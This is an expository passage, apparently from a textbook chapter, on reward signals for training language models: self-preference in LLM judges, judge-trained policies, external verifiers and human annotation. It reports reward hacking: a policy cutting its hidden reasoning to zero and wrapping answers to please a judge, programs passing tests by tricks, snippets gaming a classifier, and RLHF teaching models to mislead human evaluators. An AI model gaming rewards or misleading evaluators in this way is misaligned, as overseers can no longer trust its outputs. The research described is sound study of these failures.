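Wataoka and colleagues measured GPT-4's self-preference as a judge using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's. They define self-preference as the difference between these rates, which is 52 percentage points.

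A fair judge can also score high on this measure. Suppose a model's responses are better in 95% of pairs, people vote for the worse response 10% of the time, and the judge is always right. The judge then agrees with 99% of the votes for the model but only 32% of the votes against it, most of which are mistakes, so its measured bias is 0.67. In the GPT-4 test, people preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of pairs, so mistaken votes could account for much of the result.

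Awuni and colleagues avoid some of this problem by comparing different judges on the same responses. No model in their study judged its own text, so they measured preference for a model family. All four judges favoured their own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. Qwen's responses won 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Yi's responses, the weakest, won 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have hidden the Yi judge's bias, because Yi's weaker responses would have offset it. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for response length and, on a subset of 248 pairs, for human judgements of quality.

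*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies the same principle to medical answers by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks outside judges give it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also subtracts the preferences of human annotators and of six unrelated judges. Most of its pairings of a judge with a related model still show self-preference. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant effect across ten judges after similar controls. The judge with the largest apparent bias, Kimi K2.6, had produced work that nearly every other judge also rated highly.

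*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested another explanation. A judge that answered a question wrongly may be unable to recognise the right answer, and so vote for its own wrong one by chance. The researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the opponent the same, and measured how much the judge's support fell. The table shows some of the results.

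| Judge and test | Average support for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH500 | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. The remainder was concentrated in larger models, but these make few mistakes to test, so the MATH500 result for Qwen2.5 72B rests on 20 questions. The control answers may also have come from models related to the judge, in which case subtracting the control would remove some real preference for the judge's model family.

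### How log-probability returns through a judge

Judges may favour their own text because it is predictable to them. Wataoka and colleagues tested this on six open models, sorting response pairs by the difference in perplexity under the judge. Four of the six models favoured the more predictable response more strongly than people did. Among pairs with the same perplexity gap, whether the judge had written the response made little difference for most of them. GPT-4, which had the largest measured bias, was not included in this test because its probabilities were not available.

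In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges gave tokens from their own family's responses about twice the probability of tokens from other families' responses. Adding this difference to a statistical model of the verdicts reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that predictability causes judges to prefer their own family's responses, since good writing may also be easier to predict. An experiment to test this would have to vary predictability while keeping quality fixed.

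Predictability probably does not fully explain these preferences. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to response length and to the judge's ability to recognise its own text than to perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. The judge still preferred English to Chinese when perplexity was equal.

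Even a small preference for predictable text can bring back the sharpening caused by a log-probability reward. Suppose the judge shares the reference model's probabilities, and its score is the response's true quality q(x, y) plus λ · log π_ref(y | x). The best policy under the KL penalty is then

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^(1 + λ/β) · exp(q(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

With λ and β both at 0.1, training squares the reference probabilities while also rewarding quality. A response 20 times as likely as another receives a bonus of 0.3, so it scores higher even if the other's quality is 0.2 higher. If the judge is updated along with the policy, responses that became more likely in one round receive a larger bonus in the next.

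Most tests of self-preference compare a judge's own responses with another model's. In a self-rewarding loop, the policy writes all the candidates, so a preference for its own authorship favours none of them. The danger is that it prefers the more predictable of its own samples, which these tests don't measure. Roytburg and colleagues' control would subtract much of that preference if the other model's wrong answer were equally predictable, so the small self-preference left after their control is only limited reassurance for training.

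### Other model families and rubrics

Using a judge from another family removes the direct link to the policy's probabilities, although models from different families can still make the same errors. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference and maintained or improved accuracy, but some bias remained. The benefit came mainly from including accurate judges, and less from the variety of families.

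The choice of panel can change many labels. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four judges with panels in which one judge came from the same model family as one of the two candidates. The winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons.

Rubrics also reduce self-preference, particularly when they replace pairwise comparison, which showed much more of it in Pombal and colleagues' tests. Scoring a response directly did about as well as using a rubric. They also tested judges on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark whose criteria a program can check. Judges wrongly passed their own failed responses between 0.98 and 1.47 times as often as those of unrelated models, and the bias was statistically significant for only two of twelve judges.

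On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was whether a program passed a test, the ratio for GPT-5 was 20. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate, so this ratio describes a small share of them. The ratio could also be high because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. But when the researchers compared programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. So an objective criterion does not prevent self-preference if a language model decides whether the response meets it.

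Vaguer criteria leave more room for self-preference. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, GPT-5 scored its own responses about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjustment for its general leniency. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals increased self-preference more than criteria about accuracy. In the IFEval tests, removing criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference.

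Judges from another family can also have biases unrelated to authorship. *RLearner-LLM* (Bao, Denny and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain the answers to exam questions. GPT-4o-mini preferred a wordy fine-tuned model to a more concise DPO-trained one 69% of the time, although the concise explanations scored higher on the researchers' measure of logical precision.

Bao and colleagues chose DPO pairs by combining a language model's score with the output of a small classifier that estimates whether an explanation implies the correct answer. The classifier's score rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject. These gains are partly circular, because they used the same kind of score to select the training pairs. In one of the four exceptions, Qwen3-8B on a biology course, the score fell from 0.196 to 0.182 with the combined signal, and to about 0.14 with either signal alone.

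### Judges that reason before scoring

Developers can also train a judge to analyse responses before giving a verdict. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, argue that a judge asked to consider everything at once examines nothing closely. Their judge works in two turns:

1. It reads the request and both responses, selects a few of nine possible criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems with each response.
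2. It rereads the responses with those problems in mind and picks a winner.

Jiao and colleagues trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models this way, using GRPO on existing preference pairs. A correct verdict receives a reward of 0, a wrong one −10, and an output in the wrong format −100. They report the best overall results at the time on three reward-model benchmarks, including RewardBench and RM-Bench. The reward does not assess the judge's written analysis, so a judge can receive full reward even when its analysis is wrong.

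Reasoning can help a judge avoid being misled by style. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) trained a 26-billion-parameter judge that reasons about two responses, scores each and then ranks them. It scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3 for a 235-billion-parameter judge. Most of the lead came from the hard section, where style is misleading and the smaller judge scored 86.4 to the larger one's 77.4.

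Longer reasoning can also prevent a judge from reaching a verdict. When Raj and colleagues limited a judge's output to 4,096 tokens, its score on another benchmark fell from 88.3 to 83.7 because some outputs ended before the verdict. Developers therefore need to test a judge at the length limit they will use in training.

None of these benchmarks measures self-preference, and the evidence that reasoning reduces it is weak. Roytburg and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step and found inconsistent effects, including more self-preference in some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on IFEval.

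### An Indic model trained against a judge

Raj and colleagues used their judge to train an experimental version of a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. The policy and the judge came from different model families, NVIDIA's Nemotron and Google's Gemma respectively. To train the judge, the team had two models write responses and a third, Gemini Flash, label the better one. They did not check the judge against the preferences of Indian-language speakers.

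For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses. The program arranged them in a ring and had the judge compare each one with its two neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair. Each response was shown first in one comparison and second in the other, to cancel the effect of order. The judge saw only the final answers. Hand-written rules added rewards or penalties for script, repetition and the length of the hidden reasoning.

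The policy improved by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro. But on tasks that called for English output, the share of responses in the correct script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The policy often copied the Indian-language source text instead of translating it.

Raj and colleagues do not identify what the policy exploited to cause this fall. Training may have rewarded English output too little. In an earlier experiment, the team had rewarded only Indian-language output, and the model began to answer English prompts in Indian scripts. They prevented this by adding English prompts and rewarding English answers to them. This explanation for the later fall is untested, and the rules in that run did reward using a consistent script.

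Scores also fell by 24 to 38 points on tasks that ask for a short phrase from a passage, and the reason for this loss is clearer. Answers contained the correct phrase about as often as before, but the policy had started to wrap it in a sentence, typically adding 9 to 17 tokens. This conversational style suited the judge but made answers worse on tasks that needed only a few words.

The policy also exploited the rule about reasoning length. One version rewarded the response with the shortest reasoning. Average reasoning length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score kept rising, because the judge's input did not include the reasoning. Penalising reasoning that was either shorter or longer than a target length still shortened it by 60% and lowered scores on AIME problems by more than 25 points. The team settled on a generous limit and penalised only reasoning that exceeded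 it.

Adding mathematics and multiple-choice questions with automatic checks did not solve the problem. The team discarded any group of 16 responses that were all right or all wrong, because identical rewards give GRPO no learning signal. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 responses are right in 44% of groups. The judge had to rank the responses, so its groups were never discarded. As a result, an intended 70:30 mix of judged and checked prompts became roughly 80:20.

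The team had the trained policy write responses and, at every token, moved its probabilities towards those of the model from before the judge training. This did help, recovering 81% of the losses on the six damaged benchmarks and returning translation to its earlier level. The policy kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but it lost 2.6 points on IFEval, which had needed no repair.

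## External verifiers

A verifier checks a response against a fact that doesn't depend on any model's probabilities. If a policy answers 418 when asked for 17 × 24, a program that compares the answer with 408 gives it a reward of 0, however confident the policy was. The same answer would still get 0 after more training. A self-reward, by contrast, changes with every update, and a judge model may make the same mistakes as the policy.

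Some writers use "verifier" more broadly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides verifiers into symbolic ones (answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers), learned ones such as reward models, and hybrids that run tests and then use a judge to assess style or safety. Only symbolic verifiers produce results that don't depend on what a network learned in training.

### What each check can miss

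Answer matching suits problems with a short final answer. A program extracts the answer, usually from a marked box, and compares it with the known one. It has to recognise 0.5, 1/2 and 50% as the same value, and developers write rules for such cases by hand. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a solution with two errors that cancel out and a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question both earn the full reward.

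Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so they don't check how it handles other inputs. If the tests for a sorting function use only three short lists, a program that stores the three expected outputs passes without sorting anything. Speed, readability and security affect the result only if a test measures them.

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step follows from earlier ones, so it checks the reasoning as well as the result. He et al. cite AlphaProof, a system trained on millions of mathematical problems that software had translated into formal language. The translation is the weak point, because the checker tests only the formal statement. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. If a translation doesn't account for this, it can turn a true theorem into a false statement,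 or a hard problem into a trivial one.

Other checks use the structure of a particular task. A program can check a proposed integral by comparing numerical values at a sample of points, which is much easier than finding the integral. Developers can also hide the next words of a document and reward the policy for predicting them. These words come from outside the policy, but they show only what somebody wrote, so the policy can be rewarded for reproducing a misconception in the document.

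### From verdicts to updates

To use a verifier's verdicts in DPO, developers sample several solutions to each problem and pair one the verifier marks correct with one it marks incorrect. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) did this in rounds, sampling new solutions from the latest policy each time. It also added a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution. This guards against likelihood displacement, a particular risk here because correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem often share most of their steps.

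A pair doesn't record how often the policy succeeds. GRPO does use this information. In the arrangement that *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, a correct answer earns one fixed reward and any other answer a lower one. Normalising within the group removes the effect of the two values chosen. If a share p of the group is correct, the advantages are

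correct: √((1 − p)/p)  incorrect: −√(p/(1 − p))

When one solution in a group of 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and the others get −0.26. When 15 are correct, each gets 0.26 and the one incorrect solution gets −3.87. The sum of the positive advantages divided by the group size is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of solutions that are correct. This value is largest when half the solutions are correct and falls to zero when all or none are.

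Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which every solution fails. DPO has the same limitation, since it needs both a correct solution to choose and an incorrect one to reject. The policy therefore seldom learns from the problems it is worst at. With eight samples, a problem that it solves 1% of the time produces an all-fail group 92% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, the figure is over 99%.

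A self-reward often produces an unhelpful signal on these problems. If eight answers are all wrong but three agree, majority vote trains the policy towards the answer those three share, whereas a verifier leaves the policy unchanged.

### Verified reward and self-reward on the same model

In He and colleagues' main experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model rewarded by majority vote at first scored about as well as the one rewarded for matching known answers, but its performance then collapsed. Even while the scores were close, the majority-vote model's entropy fell faster, so its answers were becoming more uniform than the other model's.

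Zhao and colleagues also found a tie on MATH500 in their comparison on Qwen2.5-3B. These ties may have occurred because the majority answers were right often enough to replace the known ones, or because verified reward also works mainly by sharpening, at least early in training.

### New ability or better sampling

When a verifier gives correct responses a reward of 1 and all others 0, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference policy's probability of each correct response to a training problem by exp(1/β), then rescales. As β approaches zero, the policy becomes the reference policy restricted to correct responses. Verified reward, like self-reward, therefore only reweights responses the reference policy could already produce, but it favours correct responses, whereas self-reward favours common ones. The effect on problems outside the training set has to be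 measured by experiment.

Researchers study the effect of verified reward with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving a problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Yue and colleagues (2025), whose work Cai and colleagues summarise, found that verified reward often raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k for large k unchanged or lower. They concluded that verified reward mostly makes solutions the model could already produce easier to sample.

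In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. If a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training then raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Cai and colleagues repeated the measurement on five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Ordinary training with verified reward lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They then tried a method that raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the current model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and continued with GRPO. The result fits the view that a policy needs help with problems it never solves. Because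 the solutions came from a teacher, it doesn't show that verified reward alone can expand a model's abilities.

Large values of k can also overstate the base model's ability. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time. A model's wrong answers are less evenly spread than random guesses, but a policy that varies its answers will still find the right one by luck more often than a policy that repeats itself.

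Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the sharpening explanation more directly. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO on verified answers. The training raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. If it had only sharpened the base model, sharpening the model without training should give a similar gain, so they sampled from the base model's response distribution, raised to the fourth power. This is the policy that a log-probability reward produces with β = 1/3.

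Sharpening the model barely helped. On the 2024 problems, the sharpened model scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the trained model. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.8%, about the same as always taking the most likely token. On the easier MATH-500 problems, sharpening gained 2.4 points, compared with 13.3 for training. The gap between sharpening and training on MATH-500 was similar for Llama-3.2-3B and a larger Qwen model.

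The trained model's advantage came from a small number of tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues generated text with the base model, but substituted the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions.

| Who chooses the tokens | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
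| Same, with the base model's favourite token at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's favourite token at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

At these positions, training had replaced the base model's most likely token, so it did more than reinforce tokens the base model already ranked first. But the base model may already have given the replacements a fair probability, and it generated the other 96% of the text. The sharpening test is also limited, because a better sampler might have worked. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, partly because of repetition. The test also sharpened whole responses, whereas majority vote sharpens final answers by combining all the solutions that reach each one.

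Training somewhat reduced the variety of the model's answers. With 256 attempts per problem, the token-borrowing mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

The strongest case for new ability concerns tasks with several steps. Wang and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Yuan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, that argue for new combined skills. Their own explanation is that gains on single steps multiply. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it completes all five 0.24% of the time. Raising each step to 70% raises that figure to 17%. To test this, they trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on artificial algebra problems with one operation and tested them on problems with two to five. Accuracy on a multi-step problem correlated at 0.69 to 0.96 with the product of the accuracies on its steps, and some problems that had seemed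 impossible became solvable. Training also damaged some skills, including single steps, because it maximises the average reward over all problems.

Wang and colleagues treat a success rate below 2.3% as inability, because no success in 128 attempts is consistent with any rate up to that value. But a model below that threshold can still succeed. One that succeeds 0.24% of the time has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. Whether training created an ability or amplified one therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researchers allow. Either way, users benefit when a solution appears once in six attempts instead of once in 400.

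### The probability of a reference answer

Many questions have a known answer that a program cannot easily match, such as a sentence about the cause of a chemical reaction. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the policy's own probabilities to score these. After the policy writes its reasoning c and an answer, a program replaces the answer with the reference answer a* and computes

r(x, y) = (1/|a*|) · Σₜ π(a*ₜ | x, c, a*₁, …, a*ₜ₋₁)

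The reference reward is the mean probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer's tokens after its reasoning. Du and colleagues' confidence reward uses the same formula but scores the policy's own answer, so it lacks the outside information that the reference answer provides. Suppose that, after its reasoning, the policy gives the one-token answer "15" a probability of 95% when the reference is "12". The confidence reward is 0.95, but the reference reward can be at most 0.05.

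Yu and colleagues average the token probabilities because multiplying them gives unlikely tokens too much influence. For probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. Training with a likelihood based on the product gave 33.5% accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science questions, compared with 55.4% with the mean.

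Some reference answers are easy to guess from the question alone. The method therefore also computes the score without any reasoning, r₀, subtracts it, and clips the result between 0 and 1. Subtracting r₀ alone would have no effect in GRPO, because the group's mean cancels it. With clipping, all reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely than no reasoning does gets a score of zero. Without this correction, accuracy on TheoremQA fell by 2.7 points. The method also drops prompts whose rewards hardly vary, since they provide little training signal.

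The models trained on up to 77,000 questions from outside mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on four general benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based verifier | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 32.4 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.9 | 54.7 | 56.1 |

With three mathematics benchmarks included, the Qwen model averaged 53.6% with reference probabilities, 52.6% with the rules and 52.0% with a separate model trained to compare answers. These leads are small, and the rules were at a disadvantage because they often failed to recognise correct free-form answers to the training questions. Still, the results show that log-probability can be a useful reward when it is calculated for a reference answer from outside the model. The reward's dependence on the policy remains a weakness, because the score for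 the same reasoning changes as the policy trains and will be too low if the policy cannot connect that reasoning to the answer.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Some tasks need no reference answer because a solution can be checked against the problem statement. In the puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 33 from 2, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 5 × 7 − 2 works. The verifier has to check that the answer follows the rules as well as that it reaches the target, because otherwise a policy could earn the reward by answering "33".

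He and colleagues used 4,000 of these puzzles to test self-verification. The policy writes an expression, and the same model then answers a prompt asking whether the expression is correct. Its yes-or-no answer is the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base this way and compared the results with those from two other rewards, average log-probability per token and a program that checks the arithmetic. Both models reached higher accuracy with self-verification than with log-probability.

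He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward. They argue that external rewards stay reliable as the policy improves because compilers and proof checkers do. That argument applies to the arithmetic program but not to self-verification, where the verdict comes from the policy's own weights. Self-verification is therefore a self-reward, a judgement the model is prompted to give, and it can change or fail as the weights change. It works better than log-probability because the model can check a sum even when it cannot find the solution.

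Around update 200 of training, the checker's verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy trying to exploit it. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. An accuracy just over 50% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the expressions were correct. If half were, a checker that accepts everything would be 50% accurate and give GRPO no signal.

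Self-verification also depends on the model's ability to follow the checking instructions. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model started above 60% accuracy and rose to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts. The base model improved with only one of the prompts.

### Wrong verdicts and gaming

A verifier produces a false negative when it rejects a correct response and a false positive when it accepts an incorrect one. Yu and colleagues had people judge responses to 50 mathematics prompts and 50 general ones, then measured how often each verifier ranked a correct response above an incorrect one, counting ties as half. If a verifier only passes or fails responses, subtracting this figure from 1 gives the average of its false-positive and false-negative rates.

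| Verifier | Average error rate, mathematics | Average error rate, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 5% | 39% |
| Model trained to compare answers | 8% | 31% |

Yu and colleagues say the rules failed mainly by rejecting correct answers. If the rules had accepted no incorrect responses to the general questions, they would have rejected 78% of the correct ones. The sample is small and includes only prompts with both correct and incorrect responses, so the rates may differ on ordinary training data.

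Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' counts for Qwen2.5-3B showed that formatting causes false negatives even in mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.8% of MATH500 responses from the newer Qwen3-4B-Base had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer. After reinforcement learning, the share was at most 0.8%.

A false negative loses a correct example and also gives the wrong training signal. Suppose four of 16 solutions are correct but the verifier accepts only three of them. The fourth gets an advantage of −0.48 instead of 1.73, so GRPO makes a correct solution less likely. If the verifier consistently rejects a certain style of answer, the policy learns to avoid that style.

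False positives can do more harm, because they let the policy earn reward without solving the problem. Suppose 1% of a policy's programs pass the tests by a trick. On a problem it solves honestly 20% of the time, the exact solution multiplies both kinds of program by the same factor, so tricks remain about 5% of those that pass. On a problem it cannot solve, only the trick earns reward. With β = 0.1, the trick's share of the policy's programs would rise from 1% to over 99%. Adding very hard problems to the training data therefore makes tricks more likely unless the tests are strict. A trick that works on many problems is also reinforced on all of them, whereas each problem needs its own honest solution.

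Learned checks can be gamed in another way. Bao and colleagues report that training only on their classifier's estimate of whether an explanation implies the correct answer produces short snippets that repeat the answer. Because a statement implies itself, these snippets meet the criterion without explaining anything. However, the policy did not learn to do this reliably, since the training lowered the score on one biology course.

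### Open-ended tasks and mixed rewards

Requests for a letter of condolence or for advice have no answer key. To find out whether training on checkable tasks helps with such requests, Yin and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts per run, and varied the prompts and the reward separately. The reward model was an eight-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2. HumanEval tests a model's ability to write short programs. For AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another language model judged the responses, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for length. All scores are percentages.

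| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics with verifier, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
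| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

Training on verified mathematics improved conversation a good deal, but the untrained model was very poor at answering chat requests. Using the reward model on the same mathematics prompts added little. The large further gain came from using it on chat prompts, where answers can be better or worse rather than just correct or incorrect. When trained on questions from many subjects with a verifier that had learned to compare answers, the model scored only 35.1% on AlpacaEval 2.

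Transfer in the other direction was stronger. Training on chat prompts with the reward model matched training on verified mathematics on MATH500 and fell behind only on the harder AIME problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may capture some aspects of correctness. Errors in reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20% of MATH500 responses, so better formatting doesn't explain the gains.

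But the training process may account for much of the improvement in mathematics, since such different rewards gave nearly the same gain. The comparison did not include random rewards, which produced large gains in some earlier Qwen models. Training used several updates per batch, so the clipping effect behind those gains could also have occurred here. By contrast, Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-tuned Llama model got worse at mathematics after training on general requests. A base model may improve with almost any training that gets it to answer carefully, while an instruction-tuned model has more existing ability that training could damage.

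The size of chat training's advantage over training on verified mathematics also depends on the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the advantage was 31 points with a Qwen2 judge and 13 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Mixing the two rewards, by scoring the mathematics half with the verifier instead of the reward model, raised MATH500 by 2.4 points but lowered AlpacaEval 2 by 7.5. Yin and colleagues had to divide the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale, and a different divisor might have changed this trade-off. They also applied the rewards one after the other. Training on verified mathematics and then on chat gave 83.2% on MATH500, 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, though with twice as much training. The reverse order gave 80.4%, 52.2% and 80.2%.

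Adding a finer reward to a verifier doesn't always help. When Yu and colleagues combined the reference-probability reward with rule-based verdicts on mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.8% on the TheoremQA benchmark but fell from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva.

A check can also act as a gate. One version of Bao and colleagues' score multiplies the classifier's output by a language model's rating, and sets the result to zero if the explanation doesn't cover enough of the correct answer. The gate removed about 40% of the candidates. Models trained with this version and with a simple average differed by about one point on the classifier's score. Bao and colleagues write that the chosen explanation always beats the rejected one on both measures, but neither formula ensures this. An explanation with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 beats one with 0.4 and 0.6 on both the average and the product,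 even though its second score is lower.

A model can lose a property during training if no reward depends on it. The released version of Raj and colleagues' model went through reinforcement learning on four kinds of verifiable task, which improved its mathematics, science and instruction following. The rewards did not require answers in the language of the request. On questions that asked for a phrase from an Indian-language passage, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Among answers still in the right script, accuracy roughly doubled. This suggests the model could still read the passages, although the questions it answered in the right script may have been easier.

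An experimental version trained with a reward for using the right language restored this behaviour. It scored 14.6 points higher on Indian-language tests than the NVIDIA model the project started from, and 5.4 points lower on English tests. The released version scored 5.2 points higher than the NVIDIA model on the Indian-language tests and 1.7 points lower on the English ones.

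## Human judgement

How bluntly a tutor should point out a mistake has no factually correct answer for a verifier to check. On such questions, people's preferences are the standard, and reward models and judge models are only attempts to predict them. Lambert and colleagues contrast models of human preferences, which imply no best behaviour, with reward functions in control engineering, which usually do imply one, such as finishing a task with the least energy.

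Developers also ask people questions that have right answers, such as whether a program works. People can get these wrong, and they do so more often when a model has learned to win approval.

### Collecting comparisons

An annotator usually sees one prompt with two responses side by side. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares AI answers with real ones from a discussion platform, showing each pair in random order without revealing which answer came from a model. The wording of the question determines what the label measures, so annotators in that study are asked separately which answer looks more human and which they would rather endorse.

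In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators judge correctness first and consider length or fluency only when two responses are otherwise tied. They can answer "tie" or "both bad". Without those options, annotators comparing two wrong answers would have to choose one, and the label would favour the more attractive answer.

People often disagree about which response is better. For *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), crowd workers judged 2,000 comparisons, with two workers on each, and GPT-3.5 judged comparisons from the same datasets.

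| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two summaries of one Reddit post | 69% | 63% |
| Two replies to one request | 70.1% | 72% |
| Two summaries of different posts | 62% | 60% |

Suppose each comparison has one answer that careful people would give, and annotators miss it independently and equally often. Two annotators who agree 70% of the time are then each right about 82% of the time, and a majority vote of three is right 91% of the time. But voting only corrects mistakes. If 30% of people actually prefer the other response, adding votes makes the result more reliably match the majority's preference and hides the fact that a minority disagrees.

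Agreement is higher when annotators have a reference to check against. In *VISTA* (2025), students with linguistic training compared factual claims with reference documents and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Raw agreement of 70% on an evenly balanced two-way choice corresponds to an alpha of about 0.4. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), annotators given a reference answer agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9% to 94.8% of solutions to mathematics problems.

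The crowd workers' labels cost $720, or 36 cents per comparison. GPT-3.5 labelled about 50,000 comparisons for $100, or 0.2 cents each, even though it judged every pair twice to offset order effects. At those 2024 prices, labelling a million pairs would cost $360,000 with people and $2,000 with the model. Skilled annotators cost more. *Knowing Before Saying* paid master's students in technical subjects €16 an hour, so ten minutes on one difficult answer would cost about €2.70.

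### How reliable people are

Human judgement costs more than model judgement but is not always more accurate. People do resist some biases better. When Bharadwaj and colleagues paired flattering answers with neutral ones, three commercial models acting as judges preferred the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half.

The evidence on correctness is less favourable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the classical method with a separate reward model.

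Wen and colleagues trained language models on two tasks. In the first, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. They trained it with PPO against either of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs and received a reward when a program passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated human evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

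People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs they accepted, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
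|---|---|---|---|
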